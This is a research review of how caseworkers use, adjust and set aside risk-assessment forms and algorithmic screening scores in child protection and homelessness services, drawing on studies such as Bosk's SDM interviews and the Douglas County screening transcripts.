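Staff were much happier with 7ei ("seven essential ingredients"), a tool the agency had developed itself. It is based on trauma-informed care, which considers a child's behaviour in light of what the child has been through. A team discusses and scores seven areas, including the child's exposure to trauma, ability to manage emotions and relationships, and the caregivers' capacity to cope. It does not produce a recommendation. Supervisors follow the scores over time, and if a child's ability to manage emotions declines, for example, they bring in a clinical supervisor and agree on what to do next. Seventeen of the 20 interviewees valued how it helped teams come up with ideas. A consultant said it had led teams to suggest picnics or sports to some families instead of sending everybody to therapy.

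The agency's leaders refused to combine the seven scores into one index because they believed people are more likely to manipulate an assessment when a single figure depends on it. Their experience with CANS supports this belief.

The form is simple, but the agency provided a lot of support for using it, including continuing training in trauma-informed care, supervision by clinical and caregiver specialists, and advice from a national expert. Experienced staff joined special meetings to help caseworkers apply the tool. One person in each team learned the scoring definitions so that the others could concentrate on the discussion. Eleven interviewees said 7ei added to an already heavy workload, and staff still had to complete CANS because the state did not require or recognise 7ei.

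Saxena and colleagues mention an independent study that linked 7ei to better placement and permanency outcomes. It is difficult to credit the scoring itself because it came with so much training and supervision. Staff also faced less pressure over 7ei scores than over CANS scores, because no foster parent's income depended on 7ei. If the state began to pay by 7ei scores, staff would probably face the same pressure as with CANS. The tool also could not change what happened in court, where prosecutors sometimes opposed a child's return because of a parent's past, even after the family had done everything the team asked.

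### Raising scores to obtain help

Access to services, like foster parents' pay, can be a reason to raise a score. Bosk reports that Lyle and Graham (2000), in *Looks can be deceiving*, found that child protection workers inflated risk scores to obtain services for their clients. The workers used a form that was meant to be neutral to argue for families. Bosk places them in Illinois, but Lyle and Graham worked for the human services department of Ramsey County, Minnesota, so the location is uncertain.

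They examined the use of a risk form to evaluate child protection services, and inflated scores can distort an evaluation as well as a decision. Suppose a worker rates a moderate-risk family as high-risk so that it qualifies for a parenting programme. Six months later, she has no reason to exaggerate and rates the family as moderate-risk. In the records, the family's risk appears to have fallen during the programme, although nothing in the family has changed.

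In homelessness services, too, a few points can decide what help a person gets. Many American communities used the VI-SPDAT (Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool), a questionnaire, to rank people for housing, though many have since dropped it. A single adult who scored 8 or more qualified for permanent supportive housing, which combines a long-term home with services. Petry, Hsu and colleagues (2021) found that communities appeared to follow the scoring guidelines, but that some people who scored 8 or higher received rapid re-housing, a programme of shorter-term help with rent. These people returned to homelessness at three times the rate of those who moved into supportive housing. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but an applicant who scored 7 had good reason to want another point.

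Applicants supply the answers, so they can influence their scores. One respondent to a survey by Minnesota Housing, the state's housing agency, described seeing someone in a shelter who had already taken the assessment telling two others how to score higher. The respondent also thought that some people made themselves appear more stable than they were, and worried about those who had no service provider to dispute a low score. This is one person's recollection about applicants, and it does not show that caseworkers inflated answers.

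*Reliability and Validity of the Vulnerability Index-Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool (VI-SPDAT)* examined records of 1,495 people assessed between 2014 and 2016 and found problems with the tool's consistency in practice. Total scores also did not significantly predict whether people returned to homeless services. Coaching could produce such results, but so could poor questions or reluctance to discuss addiction with a stranger. The interviewer probably matters too. The National Low Income Housing Coalition (NLIHC) reports a study in which related assessments were most reliable when the same provider carried out the reassessment.

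### Advocacy and corruption

Changing a rating can help a client and damage the record at the same time, but the degree of each varies. A child who becomes depressed every holiday season will need more care, and a raised score describes the coming months better than an honest count of last month's symptoms. If a caseworker raises a score only to keep a good foster home from closing, the child may still benefit, but the file now contains symptoms the child doesn't have. When foster parents push up the rate because they regard a certain sum as standard, it is hard to see how the child benefits, except by avoiding a move.

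Saxena and Guha lean towards calling this advocacy because the workers intended to make the tool work for their clients. Good intentions only partly support that view, because the money and therapy places come from a budget that other children share, and a caseworker who helps one family rarely sees who goes without. Families with a persistent foster parent or an experienced caseworker do better than equally needy families without either. The Boston housing clerks also believed they were helping deserving applicants, but their help preserved segregation.

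Much of the fault still lies with the payment rule. Wisconsin caseworkers had to choose between an inaccurate entry and a disrupted home, and more training in accurate scoring would not have removed that choice. The state could have let them request extra money for an expected crisis and record the reason, without changing the symptom ratings. Supervisors could then have refused a bad request or noticed that the base payment rate was too low.

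### WARM ratings and the same workers' casenotes

Ratings can also differ from what a worker knows even when nobody is trying to influence the result. To see how often this happens, Saxena and colleagues reanalysed data on child protection cases in Washington State. An earlier project had converted the risks described in caseworkers' notes on 2,000 cases into numbers. The same caseworkers had completed WARM for these families, so the researchers could compare the coded notes with the WARM ratings item by item.

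The notes and the WARM ratings often disagreed. In 31.5 percent of cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the WARM rating for that item was "no risk." The figure was 27 percent for economic hardship and 23 percent for a lack of basic resources, but under 4 percent for medical evidence of medical neglect. Disagreement in the other direction was usually rarer, except on the child's inability to protect himself or herself. In 45 percent of cases where the notes indicated no such risk, the WARM rating was moderate or higher.

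Saxena and colleagues warn against reading these percentages as error rates for WARM, since the same person wrote both accounts and either could be incomplete. A caseworker might record on the form that sexual abuse had occurred but explain in the notes that the mother had since made the child safe. Workers may also have written the notes later, when they remembered different things or the situation had changed. We can't tell from the comparison how many ratings workers distorted on purpose, because it includes no evidence about motive. But it shows that a reader who has only the ratings will miss risks that the caseworker recorded in the notes.

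The researchers then built a statistical model to find which WARM items best predicted the overall risk classification. Parents' cooperation with the agency had one of the strongest effects. Each additional point of risk on that item raised the odds of a higher-risk classification by about half, with the other items held constant. The caretaker's stress also predicted the classification. Both items record the caseworker's impression, without input from the parents. A parent who distrusts an abrupt caseworker may score badly on cooperation, and the form has no place to record how the caseworker behaved. Cooperation ratings also rose and fell with ratings of parenting skill and nurturance, which may mean that one bad impression affected several answers.

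Another weakness of this model as a guide to danger is that the overall risk rating it predicts is itself a caseworker's judgment. The model therefore mainly shows which of her impressions go together with her rating. It could predict that rating well but still predict poorly whether anyone later harmed the child.

### Bent ratings as training data

Developers like structured ratings because they are much easier to analyse than casenotes. Agencies have accumulated large numbers of these ratings over the past two decades, and developers have used them to build newer predictive tools. Workers' reasons for choosing each number therefore affect these tools, though developers usually don't know what those reasons were.

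An agency might use old CANS records to build a model that predicts which foster children will need intensive therapy. Two children in those records might have had the same mild symptoms. One child's foster parents accepted the usual rate, but the other's threatened to end the placement, so the caseworker raised that child's scores, and the higher scores led to therapy. The model would reproduce this link between high scores and therapy, and it would do well when the developers tested it on other records from the agency. The test couldn't expose the mistake, because therapy would count as proof of need even when inflated scores had led to it.

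An independently recorded outcome, such as an emergency admission to a psychiatric hospital, would make a better test, but inflated scores would still distort the model's predictions. Some children have high scores because they are seriously ill. Others have high scores because their foster parents bargained well, and these children are unlikely to need a hospital. The combined group has a lower admission rate than the seriously ill children alone, so the model will underestimate the risk for a seriously ill child with the same score.

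Most of the harm to the model comes from caseworkers adjusting ratings unevenly. If every caseworker added two points to every child's total, the children would stay in the same order and the model could adjust for the difference. In Wisconsin, the changes depended on what the foster parents demanded, which beds were free and how well the caseworker knew the system. A model can't correct for these factors unless someone recorded them. It may also fail when the payment rule changes, because caseworkers will then have different reasons to adjust their ratings.

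Developers could learn about such pressures from the people who make the entries. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025), an ethnographic study of Toronto's homelessness system, found that frontline data work affects how accurate and consistent client records are, and that AI developers tend to undervalue this work. Some signs of steering are also visible in the data. If far more children score just above a payment threshold than just below it, caseworkers have probably been aiming for the threshold.

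## Assessment forms completed after the decision

A caseworker can steer a score most easily when she already knows which decision it has to support. The designers of assessment forms expect her to visit the family, gather the facts, score the form, and then decide, taking the score into account. But field researchers have found offices where workers decide first, often in conversation with a supervisor, act on the decision, and score the form later because the file must contain a completed one.

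### Structured Decision Making

Most of the evidence concerns Structured Decision Making (SDM), a set of forms that the Children's Research Center in Wisconsin developed for child protection agencies. More than 30 US states use it, and so do agencies in Australia. It has a separate tool for each main decision in a case.

| Tool | Decision it should inform | When the worker should complete it |
|---|---|---|
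| Screening and response priority | Whether to investigate a report, and how soon | When the report comes in |
| Safety assessment | Whether a child is in immediate danger | Soon after first meeting the child |
| Risk assessment | Whether to open a case, and how intensive the services should be | Before the investigation ends |
| Family and child strengths and needs | Which services to offer | After a case opens |
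| Risk reassessment and reunification assessment | Whether to close a case or return a child home | When the agency reviews an open case |

Agencies set deadlines that follow this sequence. The Los Angeles County Department of Children and Family Services gives hotline staff until the end of their shift to complete the screening tool. Investigators have two business days after first seeing the family to complete the safety assessment (*Submission and Approval of Structured Decision Making (SDM) Tools*, 2022).

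The safety assessment covers immediate danger, and the risk assessment estimates the likelihood of future maltreatment. The risk assessment is actuarial, meaning its designers chose the items because research had linked them to later maltreatment. The items include earlier investigations, the number and ages of the children, domestic violence, and whether the parents were abused as children. There are four risk levels, from low to intensive.

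The Children's Research Center states that its assessments "do not MAKE decisions" and that workers should test each result against their own clinical judgment and the family's view. If these disagree, staff are supposed to keep talking until they resolve the difference. Agencies write their own override rules. In "State A," one of the two states Bosk studied, workers could override a risk level to raise it but not to lower it. She argues that such rules, which aim to avoid leaving children in dangerous homes, may lead to more unwarranted separations.

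### Queensland

Queensland adopted SDM after a 2004 inquiry into its child protection system. The blog post *why are changes made in child protection* (2014) quotes the inquiry's call for tools to "regulate, standardize and record" frontline decisions. Recording decisions was therefore one of SDM's purposes from the start.

*Child Protection Practitioners and Decision-Making Tools* (2009), by Gillingham and Humphreys, reports an ethnography of how practitioners in the state's Department of Child Safety used four of the SDM tools during intake and investigation. The practitioners did not use them as the designers intended. Gillingham (2009) focused on the Family Risk Evaluation Tool, Queensland's version of the risk assessment, which was meant to help the department direct its services to the children who needed them most. Practitioners did not use it to make decisions, and they described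 it as "just another form to fill in". Gillingham concluded that the tool was therefore ineffective at targeting services. Better items would not have changed this, because a score can't affect which families receive services if staff choose them without it.

Gillingham and Humphreys also found that the tools tended to undermine the development of expertise. Gillingham returned to this in *Decision-making tools and the development of expertise in child protection practitioners* (2011), asking in the subtitle whether agencies are "just breeding workers who are good at ticking boxes". Newcomers and veterans may use the forms differently, which could explain how some workers come to depend on the tools despite the finding that nobody consults the risk tool. New practitioners, who lack the experience to know what to do, seem to get the most from the forms, and they are also the people who still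 have to learn to judge a case. The forms also take time that a new worker could spend with families. An ethnography of one department can't show how expert its staff would have become without the tools. The practitioners in Gillingham's study thought higher education would improve decisions more than SDM had, which is plausible, but the study did not test it.

Queensland Child Safety still uses SDM. Under its current policy, *Structured Decision Making*, staff are to use SDM "in conjunction with professional judgement". The policy lists a safety assessment and assessments of the parents' and the child's strengths and needs, but no family risk evaluation.

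Staff in England and Wales worked in a similar way with forms that gave no actuarial score. *Risk, Instrumentalism and the Humane Project in Social Work* (Broadhurst, Hall and colleagues, 2010) draws on a study of five local authorities that included 280 days of observation and 60 formal interviews. Social workers completed the required assessments, but informal reasoning about trust, compassion and the particular family continued to shape what they did. A student social worker in a team for disabled children described a national template with a long part on "parenting capacity". The parents had asked for help with a disabled child and could take offence at these questions, so the student moved further from the template as the assessment went on. A worker may have a good reason to set a form aside, in this case that its designers had other families in mind. Broadhurst and colleagues add that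 informal reasoning can also be wrong, and they did not measure whether it led to better decisions.

### The same instrument in two states

Bosk's interviews in State A and a second state, State B, show how much the order in which workers make decisions and complete the form depends on the consequences an agency attaches to the score. State A's legislature requires SDM in all child protection casework, and the risk level has fixed consequences. When an investigator finds enough evidence of maltreatment, a low or moderate risk level puts the family in Category III, and the agency refers it to community services. A high level puts the family in Category II, which makes child protection services compulsory. The name of the adult responsible also goes on the state's Central Registry, which bars people from jobs involving contact with children, so a difference of one or two points on the form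 can determine whether a parent is barred from those jobs.

State B also requires a risk assessment in every investigation, but there the investigator and supervisor decide together after considering all the facts they have collected. Most workers described how they handled a neglect case without mentioning SDM, although they did mention other paperwork. Melanie, a treatment worker, said "you're not really doing that risk assessment until you're like finalizing your investigation". By then she had usually discussed the direction of the case with her supervisor at least once. Workers could not sign off on a case in the computer system without the form, but this gave them no reason to complete it earlier.

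Supervisors in State B seldom corrected this. Agnes, who supervised caseworkers, said the forms for returning children home were usually "more like a confirmation" of a decision staff had already made. She thought reading everything in a file might change the direction of some cases, for better or worse, but she didn't have time. Another worker could not remember a supervisor ever disagreeing with one of her assessments. An investigator estimated that the agency was staying involved with half the families on her caseload even though they had scored low. Staff also gave great weight to advice from other sources, including teams of medical, legal and psychological specialists. Bosk spent about a month watching workers make decisions and saw folders full of assessment instruments. The agency kept adding new ones without withdrawing the old.

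A few people in State B did use SDM to decide. A program manager told two investigators who were stuck on a complex case to complete the risk assessment and let the result determine whether to open the case. One supervisor used the forms when she thought a worker's decision was based on emotion.

### When the score and the worker disagreed

Workers in State A could not ignore the score, even when they disagreed with it. Eleven of the 35 interviewed there considered themselves free to decide cases on their own. They made the decision first and then filled in the form so that the score matched. One of them, Matt, said he started writing up a case under the category he had chosen without looking at the form's result, and that the two matched 99.9 percent of the time. When they did not, he said, "I've got to go back and fix it". He would reread the answers and decide that some problem was less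 serious than he had thought, or change the category.

Workers could often do this without writing anything plainly false. Another of the eleven, William, pointed to an item on whether the main caretaker currently has a substance abuse problem. If a mother has entered treatment voluntarily and is doing well, one worker will answer yes because she needed treatment, and another will answer no because it is working. William said his assessment conflicted with the form in about 60 percent of cases. He considered it a professional duty to make the form reflect what he had seen, given how the result could affect a family.

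The other 24 workers felt bound by the result, and 11 of them resented this. In one of Angela's cases, a father had whipped his child and left a bruise. He had recently married a woman with a history of child protection cases, and her history raised his risk level to high, which put him on the registry. Angela went over the form again to see whether she had "clicked on the wrong button". She found no mistake and let the result stand. A colleague, Lila, went through one assessment three times. When a third worker, Dorothy, told her supervisor that a case should not be opened, the supervisor checked the answers with her and told her to rely on the system.

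The remaining 13 were glad that the decision was out of their hands, since this protected families from a worker's dislikes and workers from being accused of acting on them. Keisha, for example, spent up to two hours on each risk assessment and considered it the most accurate part of her report. But she also described a mother and two children whose home was stacked five feet high with rubbish. She should have confirmed neglect, and the form would probably have led to the children's removal. Instead, with her supervisor's permission, she kept the investigation open for months and helped clear the house. Because the home's condition had improved, she did not need to alter any answers on the form.

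*The goldilocks problem* (Bosk and Feely, 2020) attributes such differences to the two states' policies and to a conflict within the tool between statistical prediction and professional judgment, not to individual workers. The title refers to one state that held staff too tightly to the score and another that held them too loosely. In UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?*, Feely explains that the developers wanted agencies to combine the score with judgment but never gave them a method for doing so. The advice to keep talking does not provide one, because it leaves open how much weight to give a "high" score when a worker who has met the family is not worried.

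The contrast between the states supports the argument about policy, although they also differed in other ways, such as State B's specialist teams. Individual workers seem to matter more than Bosk and Feely allow. All 35 workers in State A were under the same rules, but only a third manipulated the form. In her dissertation, Bosk reports that those who did tended to be white, male or experienced, and that black, female and newer workers more often felt bound by it. Workers with more standing may expect less trouble for breaking the rules. But her State A sample included only six white men, so the pattern is only suggestive and needs testing elsewhere.

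### Missed deadlines in Los Angeles

Interviews show the order in which workers say they do things, but computer records can also show when a form entered the system. The best evidence of this kind comes from Los Angeles County. The California State Auditor's *Audit Results* examined 30 investigations there and found that staff had missed the 48-hour deadline for 25 of the 30 safety assessments. These assessments are meant to establish whether a child is in immediate danger, but one was completed 112 days after the first visit, too late to serve that purpose.

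County-wide figures were better. In the financial year 2017–18, social workers completed 72 percent of safety assessments on time and 18 percent late, and never completed the other 10 percent. For risk assessments, due within 30 days of the start of an investigation, the figures were 76, 16 and 8 percent. At the county-wide rates for the five years the auditors covered, about ten safety assessments in a typical sample of 30 would have missed the deadline. The auditors' count of 25 is too high to be chance, so they probably examined harder cases or measured lateness differently. The county-wide figures are the safer guide to how common the problem was.

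The forms also contained errors and omissions. In three cases, social workers recorded that homes they had not visited were safe and free of hazards. Twelve of the 30 risk assessments left out important facts that were in the case files, such as the age of a very young child or the results of earlier investigations. Supervisors could have caught the errors, but across the county they approved 27 percent of risk assessments only after the investigation had closed and never approved another 6 percent. The department's director told the auditors that a review had found some social workers treating the assessments as an extra bureaucratic step instead of a tool for making decisions. This was probably the Children's Research Center's review of how the county used SDM, which Los Angeles County DCFS's *Timely Submission and Approval of Structured Decision Making (SDM) Tools* (2019) describes.

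San Francisco County also had problems. In 2014 the California State Auditor had told its child welfare agency to make sure that supervisors reviewed SDM assessments promptly (*Report 2013-110 Recommendation 16 Responses*, 2014). The agency responded with deadlines for supervisors and software to monitor them.

Los Angeles County's computer system now emails a social worker when a safety assessment is 3 days overdue, the supervisor at 10 days, and more senior managers at 15 and 20 days, according to a guide by Los Angeles County DCFS. These alerts probably get more forms in on time, but they don't show whether a form influenced the decision. An investigator who removes a child on Monday afternoon and completes the safety assessment on Tuesday has met the deadline. Late entry can also mislead, because a worker may have gone through the items on paper during the visit and typed them in weeks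 later. A submission date is strong evidence only when it falls well after the decision. To find out whether the assessment came first, an agency would also have to record when the worker reached the decision, which may be long before the worker enters it.

### How a late form changes the record

A form completed after the decision looks like the reason for it, because the file shows a risk level, the answers behind it and an action that fits. The accounting clerks in Suchman's study also completed their papers afterwards, but they were reconstructing what the firm owed. A caseworker who fits her answers to her conclusion does not record that she had another reason for it. A parent may then spend her appeal disputing whether she "currently" has a drug problem, when the worker was concerned about something that happened during a visit.

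The practice also raises the apparent agreement between workers and the tool. Suppose that workers' judgments and independently scored forms would agree in 70 of 100 cases. If workers revise the form to match their judgment in 20 of the other 30, the files will show agreement in 90. A manager who sees that figure may conclude, without justification, that staff follow the tool or that the tool captures what good workers know. Matt said he almost never disagreed with the form and William said he disagreed more often than not, yet both would leave files in which the score and the decision matched.

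Override counts are misleading for a related reason. State A allowed only upward overrides, so workers who thought a score too low could record their disagreement, while those who thought it too high had to change their answers or accept the score. An analyst who relied on the override records would conclude that workers only ever thought scores were too low. But the workers who felt bound by the form most often complained to Bosk that it rated families as high risk because of things outside the parents' control.

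Completing forms after the decision also weakens later tests of the tool. Researchers validate a risk assessment by checking whether families with high scores return to the agency more often than families with low scores. If workers have adjusted the scores to match their own judgment, the test partly measures that judgment, and the result is weaker evidence about the points system. Scherz described American risk tools as giving unresolved conflicts between protecting children and preserving families "the appearance of technocratic regularity". Adjusted forms can give the evidence for these tools the same appearance.

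### Actuarial methods and professional judgment

The case for forms like SDM starts from how poor unaided judgment can be. In one study that Bosk cites, child welfare workers who read the same case agreed on what should happen only 25 percent of the time. Psychologists distinguish clinical judgment, in which a professional combines the facts in her head, from actuarial methods, which fix in advance which facts count and how much. More than 100 studies across several fields have found that actuarial methods predict better. A likely reason is that a formula gives a fact such as an earlier investigation the same weight every time, while a worker may be swayed by a bad week or a rude parent.

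Bosk accepts that clinical judgment has well-known weaknesses, but child protection is a harder setting for a formula than most. Broadhurst and colleagues argue that prediction works best where people can define the outcome clearly, as with reoffending, and that neglect has no clear definition. A 2004 evaluation of Minnesota's SDM risk assessment raised doubts about how well it separated low-risk from high-risk families. Workers tend to agree on items such as the number of children but to differ on whether a parent is cooperating, so their answers still contain some of the inconsistency the form was meant to remove.

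The studies that favour formulas compare a calculated result with a person's judgment, so even a very accurate formula would not justify what happened in these offices. When a worker chooses the answers to produce a result, the score reflects her own judgment and loses the advantage of consistency. In State B, many workers may have scored the form honestly, but too late for its accuracy to help the family. The research supports using the score before deciding, but gives little support to requiring a completed form in every file.

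A form completed after the decision may still prompt a second look. The items may remind a worker of an earlier investigation or a child's disability that she had overlooked, while she can still change the decision. Ann, an investigator in State A, said the items sometimes showed her that a case was more or less serious than she had thought. Rob, who called the risk assessment "an extremely poor tool", remembered one case in which he could not choose between two categories. His supervisor told him to complete the form as thoroughly as he could and see what came out, and he accepted the result.

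Rob and the two investigators in State B had not yet made up their minds. Workers who had already decided reviewed the form rather than their decision. Matt reread his answers to find one he could change, and Angela and Lila looked for errors in the form because they were not allowed to act on their doubts about its result. A second look probably helps most when the worker is undecided and a supervisor takes an interest in the answer. Neither condition was common in State B, and in Los Angeles many supervisors approved the forms too late to prompt a second look.

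The Los Angeles audit suggests that agencies may miss families at risk when they disregard a score. SDM guidelines advise opening a case when the risk is high or very high, even if the investigation was inconclusive, but the county opened cases only when it had confirmed the allegation. The auditors found three families with high scores and inconclusive investigations for whom the county did not open cases. The county later received new allegations about two of them. Three families are far too few to establish that the scores were right, and the audit does not give the number of high-scoring families who were never reported again. Opening every such case would also have drawbacks. Feely points out that needless investigations fall heavily on marginalized communities and make families distrust the system.

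Bosk proposes that workers write a short account of how the score fits the family, discuss each case with an experienced clinician, and be able to lower a risk level as well as raise it after a case conference. Files would then show when a worker had disagreed with the score and why, which neither state's records did. But the discussion would have to come before the decision, and it would take time from people like Agnes, who could not read all the documents she already had.

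## How screening teams use and set aside risk scores

Caseworkers can change their answers on an assessment form until the result fits a decision they have already made. The screening teams in Douglas County could not do this with a computed risk score, because nobody in the room had entered the data behind it. The county also had them open the score after reaching a first decision, so it sometimes contradicted what they had just agreed. The transcripts that Eiermann and colleagues analysed show whether the teams then reconsidered, ignored the score or found a reason to discount it.

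### From the family's history to the score

Teams decided some of the 207 reports without a score, because an administrator used an online randomiser each morning to choose which teams would see one. The whole discussion of a report averaged 12.15 minutes. Every team began with the family's history and the new report, then deliberated for just under three minutes on average. Teams dealt quickly with reports about families that had no history if the allegations concerned only the past or clearly fell short of maltreatment.

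Most reports were harder to judge, because teams often lacked facts about the new allegation and some families had so many earlier reports that it was difficult to tell which were relevant. A score computed from old records could help a team make sense of a long history, but it could not supply the missing facts about the new allegation.

Workers often guessed the score before opening it, and sometimes they made a game of it. One worker guessed 8 and, after hearing that the family's history was "not too bad", kept that guess even though someone had suggested 15. Workers relied heavily on the family's history. One said that a family with 29 earlier reports was bound to score high, and others expected low scores for families new to the agency. They also expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the model did not use criminal records.

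The workers were guessing the model's score, which is different from judging how much danger the child was in. A worker could be very worried about a child and still expect a low score because the family was unknown to the agency. This suggests that the workers had a reasonable idea of what drove the scores. It also meant they had an explanation ready when a score differed from their own judgment.

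### Welcome scores and useless ones

When the score matched the decision, the team noted this and moved on to the next report. Workers said that a low score on a report they were closing "makes sense" or "sounds about right". Eiermann and colleagues found no instance of a worker questioning a score that agreed with the team.

Workers examined the tool's weaknesses only when they disliked its output, which is understandable in a busy meeting. A first report about a family may get a low score largely because the records contain so little. Workers pointed this out when they thought a score was too low. But when a team closes a report and finds a score of 2, that score may also reflect sparse records, and it may reassure the team more than it should.

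Scores near the middle of the 20-point scale frustrated the teams. They had to either investigate or close each report and could not postpone the choice, and these scores did not seem to help them decide. One team that could not decide whether a complicated report justified an investigation opened the score and found an 8. A worker said this was probably close to how they were feeling, "like, eh?" Another worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and a third considered such scores useless.

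The screen also showed the percentage of children at each score whom the authorities later removed from home. Teams could have chosen a percentage above which they would normally investigate, but none did, and workers discussed only the score. Eiermann and colleagues suggest that workers overlooked the percentages because the score was more prominent, or that the percentages differed too little in the middle of the scale to seem useful. If the score's prominence was the reason, the problem was partly one of screen design. An 8, for example, looks middling on a dial that runs to 20, but children with that score were in the group with less than a 5 percent chance of removal.

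Discounting mid-range scores greatly limits how much the scores can help. Teams most need help when they are undecided, and on those reports they got it only if the score was very high or very low. When a team already leaned strongly one way, an extreme score either confirmed its decision or gave it something to dispute.

### Explaining away disagreement

Workers discussed scores longest when they disagreed with them. They usually looked for a fault in the tool and did not change the decision. They gave three kinds of explanation.

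The most common-sense objection was that the tool gave too much weight to the past. One team planned to investigate because a child had been hurt in a fight with the mother. A worker speculated that without the family's earlier records the score "would be a 1", since the model had no data on the injury. In another case, the only record was a drink-driving charge, but the current concern was that a divorce had triggered drinking and drug use. A worker thought the score was probably low because old data could not reflect these developments. Another team closed a report that had scored 19, reasoning that the parents' drug problems were in the past and that the agency had already investigated them.

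Workers also suspected that the model weighted the wrong facts. They thought that alcohol, sexual abuse and the presence of young children strongly affected its scores. When a report mentioned that the parents had been sober for two weeks, the team attributed the high score to "the alcohol". The workers themselves cared about drinking mainly when it endangered the child, for instance when a parent drove drunk with the child in the car. They could not check their suspicions because the county had not trained them in the model's technical details.

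Finally, workers argued that the tool lacked context. They trusted a nurse or police officer more than an adult in a custody battle, and they knew which families were already getting counselling. One team thought a score was too high because it reflected old allegations against a biological parent. The child was temporarily living with a new step-parent and did not stay overnight with the biological parent. Another team closed a neglect report that had scored 19 after a worker pointed out that the child had food and soap and had eventually got home from school.

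Some of these objections were sound. The score is not based on the current allegation, so a team that knows about a fresh injury should take it into account. The argument that old problems are "from the past" is weaker. The model uses past records because they help to predict removal, and they remain informative even if the problems were already investigated.

The larger problem is that workers could explain away almost any score, blaming a high one on too much history and a low one on too little. Such an explanation may be correct, but a team that can always find one will rarely learn that its first decision was wrong. Workers also got no information in the meeting about how similar cases had turned out, which might have shown them when their explanations were correct.

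Eiermann and colleagues found that workers used the tool selectively, accepting some scores and discounting others. One worker said a score had surprised them but added, "it doesn't really actually change my mind". The researchers found no resistance to the tool on principle, and workers did not treat it as a threat to their authority.

### Two changed decisions

In two cases, a high score changed the outcome. The first was an allegation of physical abuse that lacked crucial information. The team had decided to close it, but the score was 16. A worker then brought up the child's lacerations again. A colleague thought they could have come from scratching, but the first worker replied that nobody could rule out abuse, and the team reversed its decision.

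The second report alleged sexual abuse of a child. The team's reason for closing it was that the child already had another open report. After seeing a score of 20, a worker felt uncomfortable and said somebody needed to talk to the family. The team messaged the colleagues responsible for the open report about the new concerns and proposed combining the two reports into one investigation.

In both cases, the high score led workers to reconsider a doubt or a gap in the plan that existed before they saw the score, so they were not simply following the number. Both decisions also shifted towards investigation. Eiermann and colleagues describe no case in which a low score led a team to close a report it had meant to investigate. Workers probably find it easier to justify an unnecessary visit than a closed report about a child who is later hurt.

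Two changes in 207 reports understates how much the scores influenced decisions, because the 207 include reports where the team saw no score and reports where the score agreed with the team's decision. A more useful figure would be the share of clear disagreements that ended in a change. That share would be higher than one in a hundred but still low, judging by how often workers defended their decisions in the transcripts.

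### The statistical test

Eiermann and colleagues also checked whether teams investigated high-scoring reports more often than low-scoring ones. They used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of an investigation changed with each additional point of score. The coefficient was −0.02 (standard error 0.04, p = 0.72), which corresponds to about 2 percent lower odds per point. If there were no relationship, a coefficient at least this far from zero would occur 72 percent of the time. The researchers interpreted the result as confirming that scores rarely led teams to reconsider.

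The result is consistent with that interpretation but can't establish it, partly because the sample is small. The standard error of 0.04 gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.10 to 0.06. For two reports ten points apart, this interval ranges from the higher-scoring report having about 60 percent lower odds of investigation to it having about 80 percent higher odds.

A more basic problem is that the test measures whether decisions were correlated with scores, not whether seeing a score affected a decision. Suppose that teams without scores investigate 50 of every 100 low-scoring reports and 30 of every 100 high-scoring ones, because many high-scoring families already have a caseworker. Teams that see the scores investigate 40 of every 100 in both groups. Their decisions show no correlation with the scores, yet seeing the scores changed the investigation rate by ten percentage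 points in each group. Only a comparison with teams that did not see scores would reveal the change.

The example is invented, but open cases did complicate decisions in Douglas County. Teams justified four closures by noting that the family was already in contact with social workers or that someone had referred the parents to a substance abuse counsellor. State rules let staff address a new concern within an open assessment. A closed report about a high-scoring family could therefore mean that a colleague was handling the problem.

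It would also be a mistake to conclude from a strong relationship between scores and decisions that teams used the scores. Teams that never opened a score could still produce that relationship if they gave a lot of weight to family history, because the model does too. Sticking to a first decision after seeing the score is therefore not enough to produce a flat line. The first decisions must also have been only weakly related to the scores.

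That appears to have been the case in Douglas County before the tool arrived. Vaithianathan and colleagues calculated scores after the fact for reports from January 2016 to April 2017. The county had screened in 46 percent of children with a score of 1 and under 60 percent of those with a score of 20, a difference of at most 14 percentage points. On the regression's scale, this is a slope of about 0.03 per point, well within the confidence interval from the transcripts. The teams in the recordings may have decided much as their predecessors had, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate change.

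Fitting a single slope also means assuming every extra point matters equally, which conflicts with what the workers said about middling scores. If teams react only to a 19 or 20, a line fitted through all 20 scores may miss the effect. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo report a pattern consistent with this in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, a randomised evaluation covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors used a score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others.

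The way a score is displayed can have a similar effect. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States whose teams saw a score from 1 to 20 together with a colour. They compared reports with nearly the same predicted risk on either side of a colour boundary. Crossing from medium to high risk made no clear difference, but crossing from orange to red, the highest category, was associated with more investigations. This pattern is only suggestive, because there were unexpectedly fewer investigations just above the boundary between very low and low risk. Still, it fits the Douglas County workers' habit of noticing the extremes.

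Scores can also change which facts a team discusses. *Better Together?* reports a trial of a similar tool at another agency. Teams with access to the tool shifted investigations towards children at greater likelihood of harm, although they did not investigate more high-scoring children. Their meeting notes also referred more to family structure and to recent changes in light of the family's history. The score may have saved them effort in piecing together that history. A regression of decisions on scores would not have shown this benefit, because the teams were not following the scores.

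### Snow's interviews and "artificing"

The Douglas County workers mostly defended their own decisions, but most of the practitioners Snow interviewed described themselves as more open to persuasion. She started from the economist Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which administrators use their intuition and the information they can get in the time they have to reach a decision that is good enough, rather than seeking the best possible one. Snow coined the word "artificing" for what workers do when they combine an algorithmic tool's output with their own judgment in this process.

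The word refers to the nine of the 13 practitioners in her study who were willing to reconsider a decision because of the tool. Five said it had no effect on their decisions, and one deferred to it. The figures add up to 15 because two people fell into two categories.

Artificing took several forms. Some practitioners used the tool to set priorities or to start a conversation with a family earlier. One compared the tool to advice from an experienced colleague. Another, who used a British dashboard that flagged children, knew that its data were out of date. She used the flags to choose which children to discuss, then gave partner organisations two weeks' notice so that they could bring current information to the meeting.

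The one case of deference came from a hypothetical scenario. The practitioner had said that even five flags would not guide her decision. Snow then asked her to imagine a child with five flags whom she had met and not been worried about, and the practitioner said she would investigate immediately. Snow suspects she was being cautious more than blindly trusting the tool. Nobody in the study described dropping a case against their own judgment because the tool showed low risk. The two reversals in Douglas County also went in the cautious direction.

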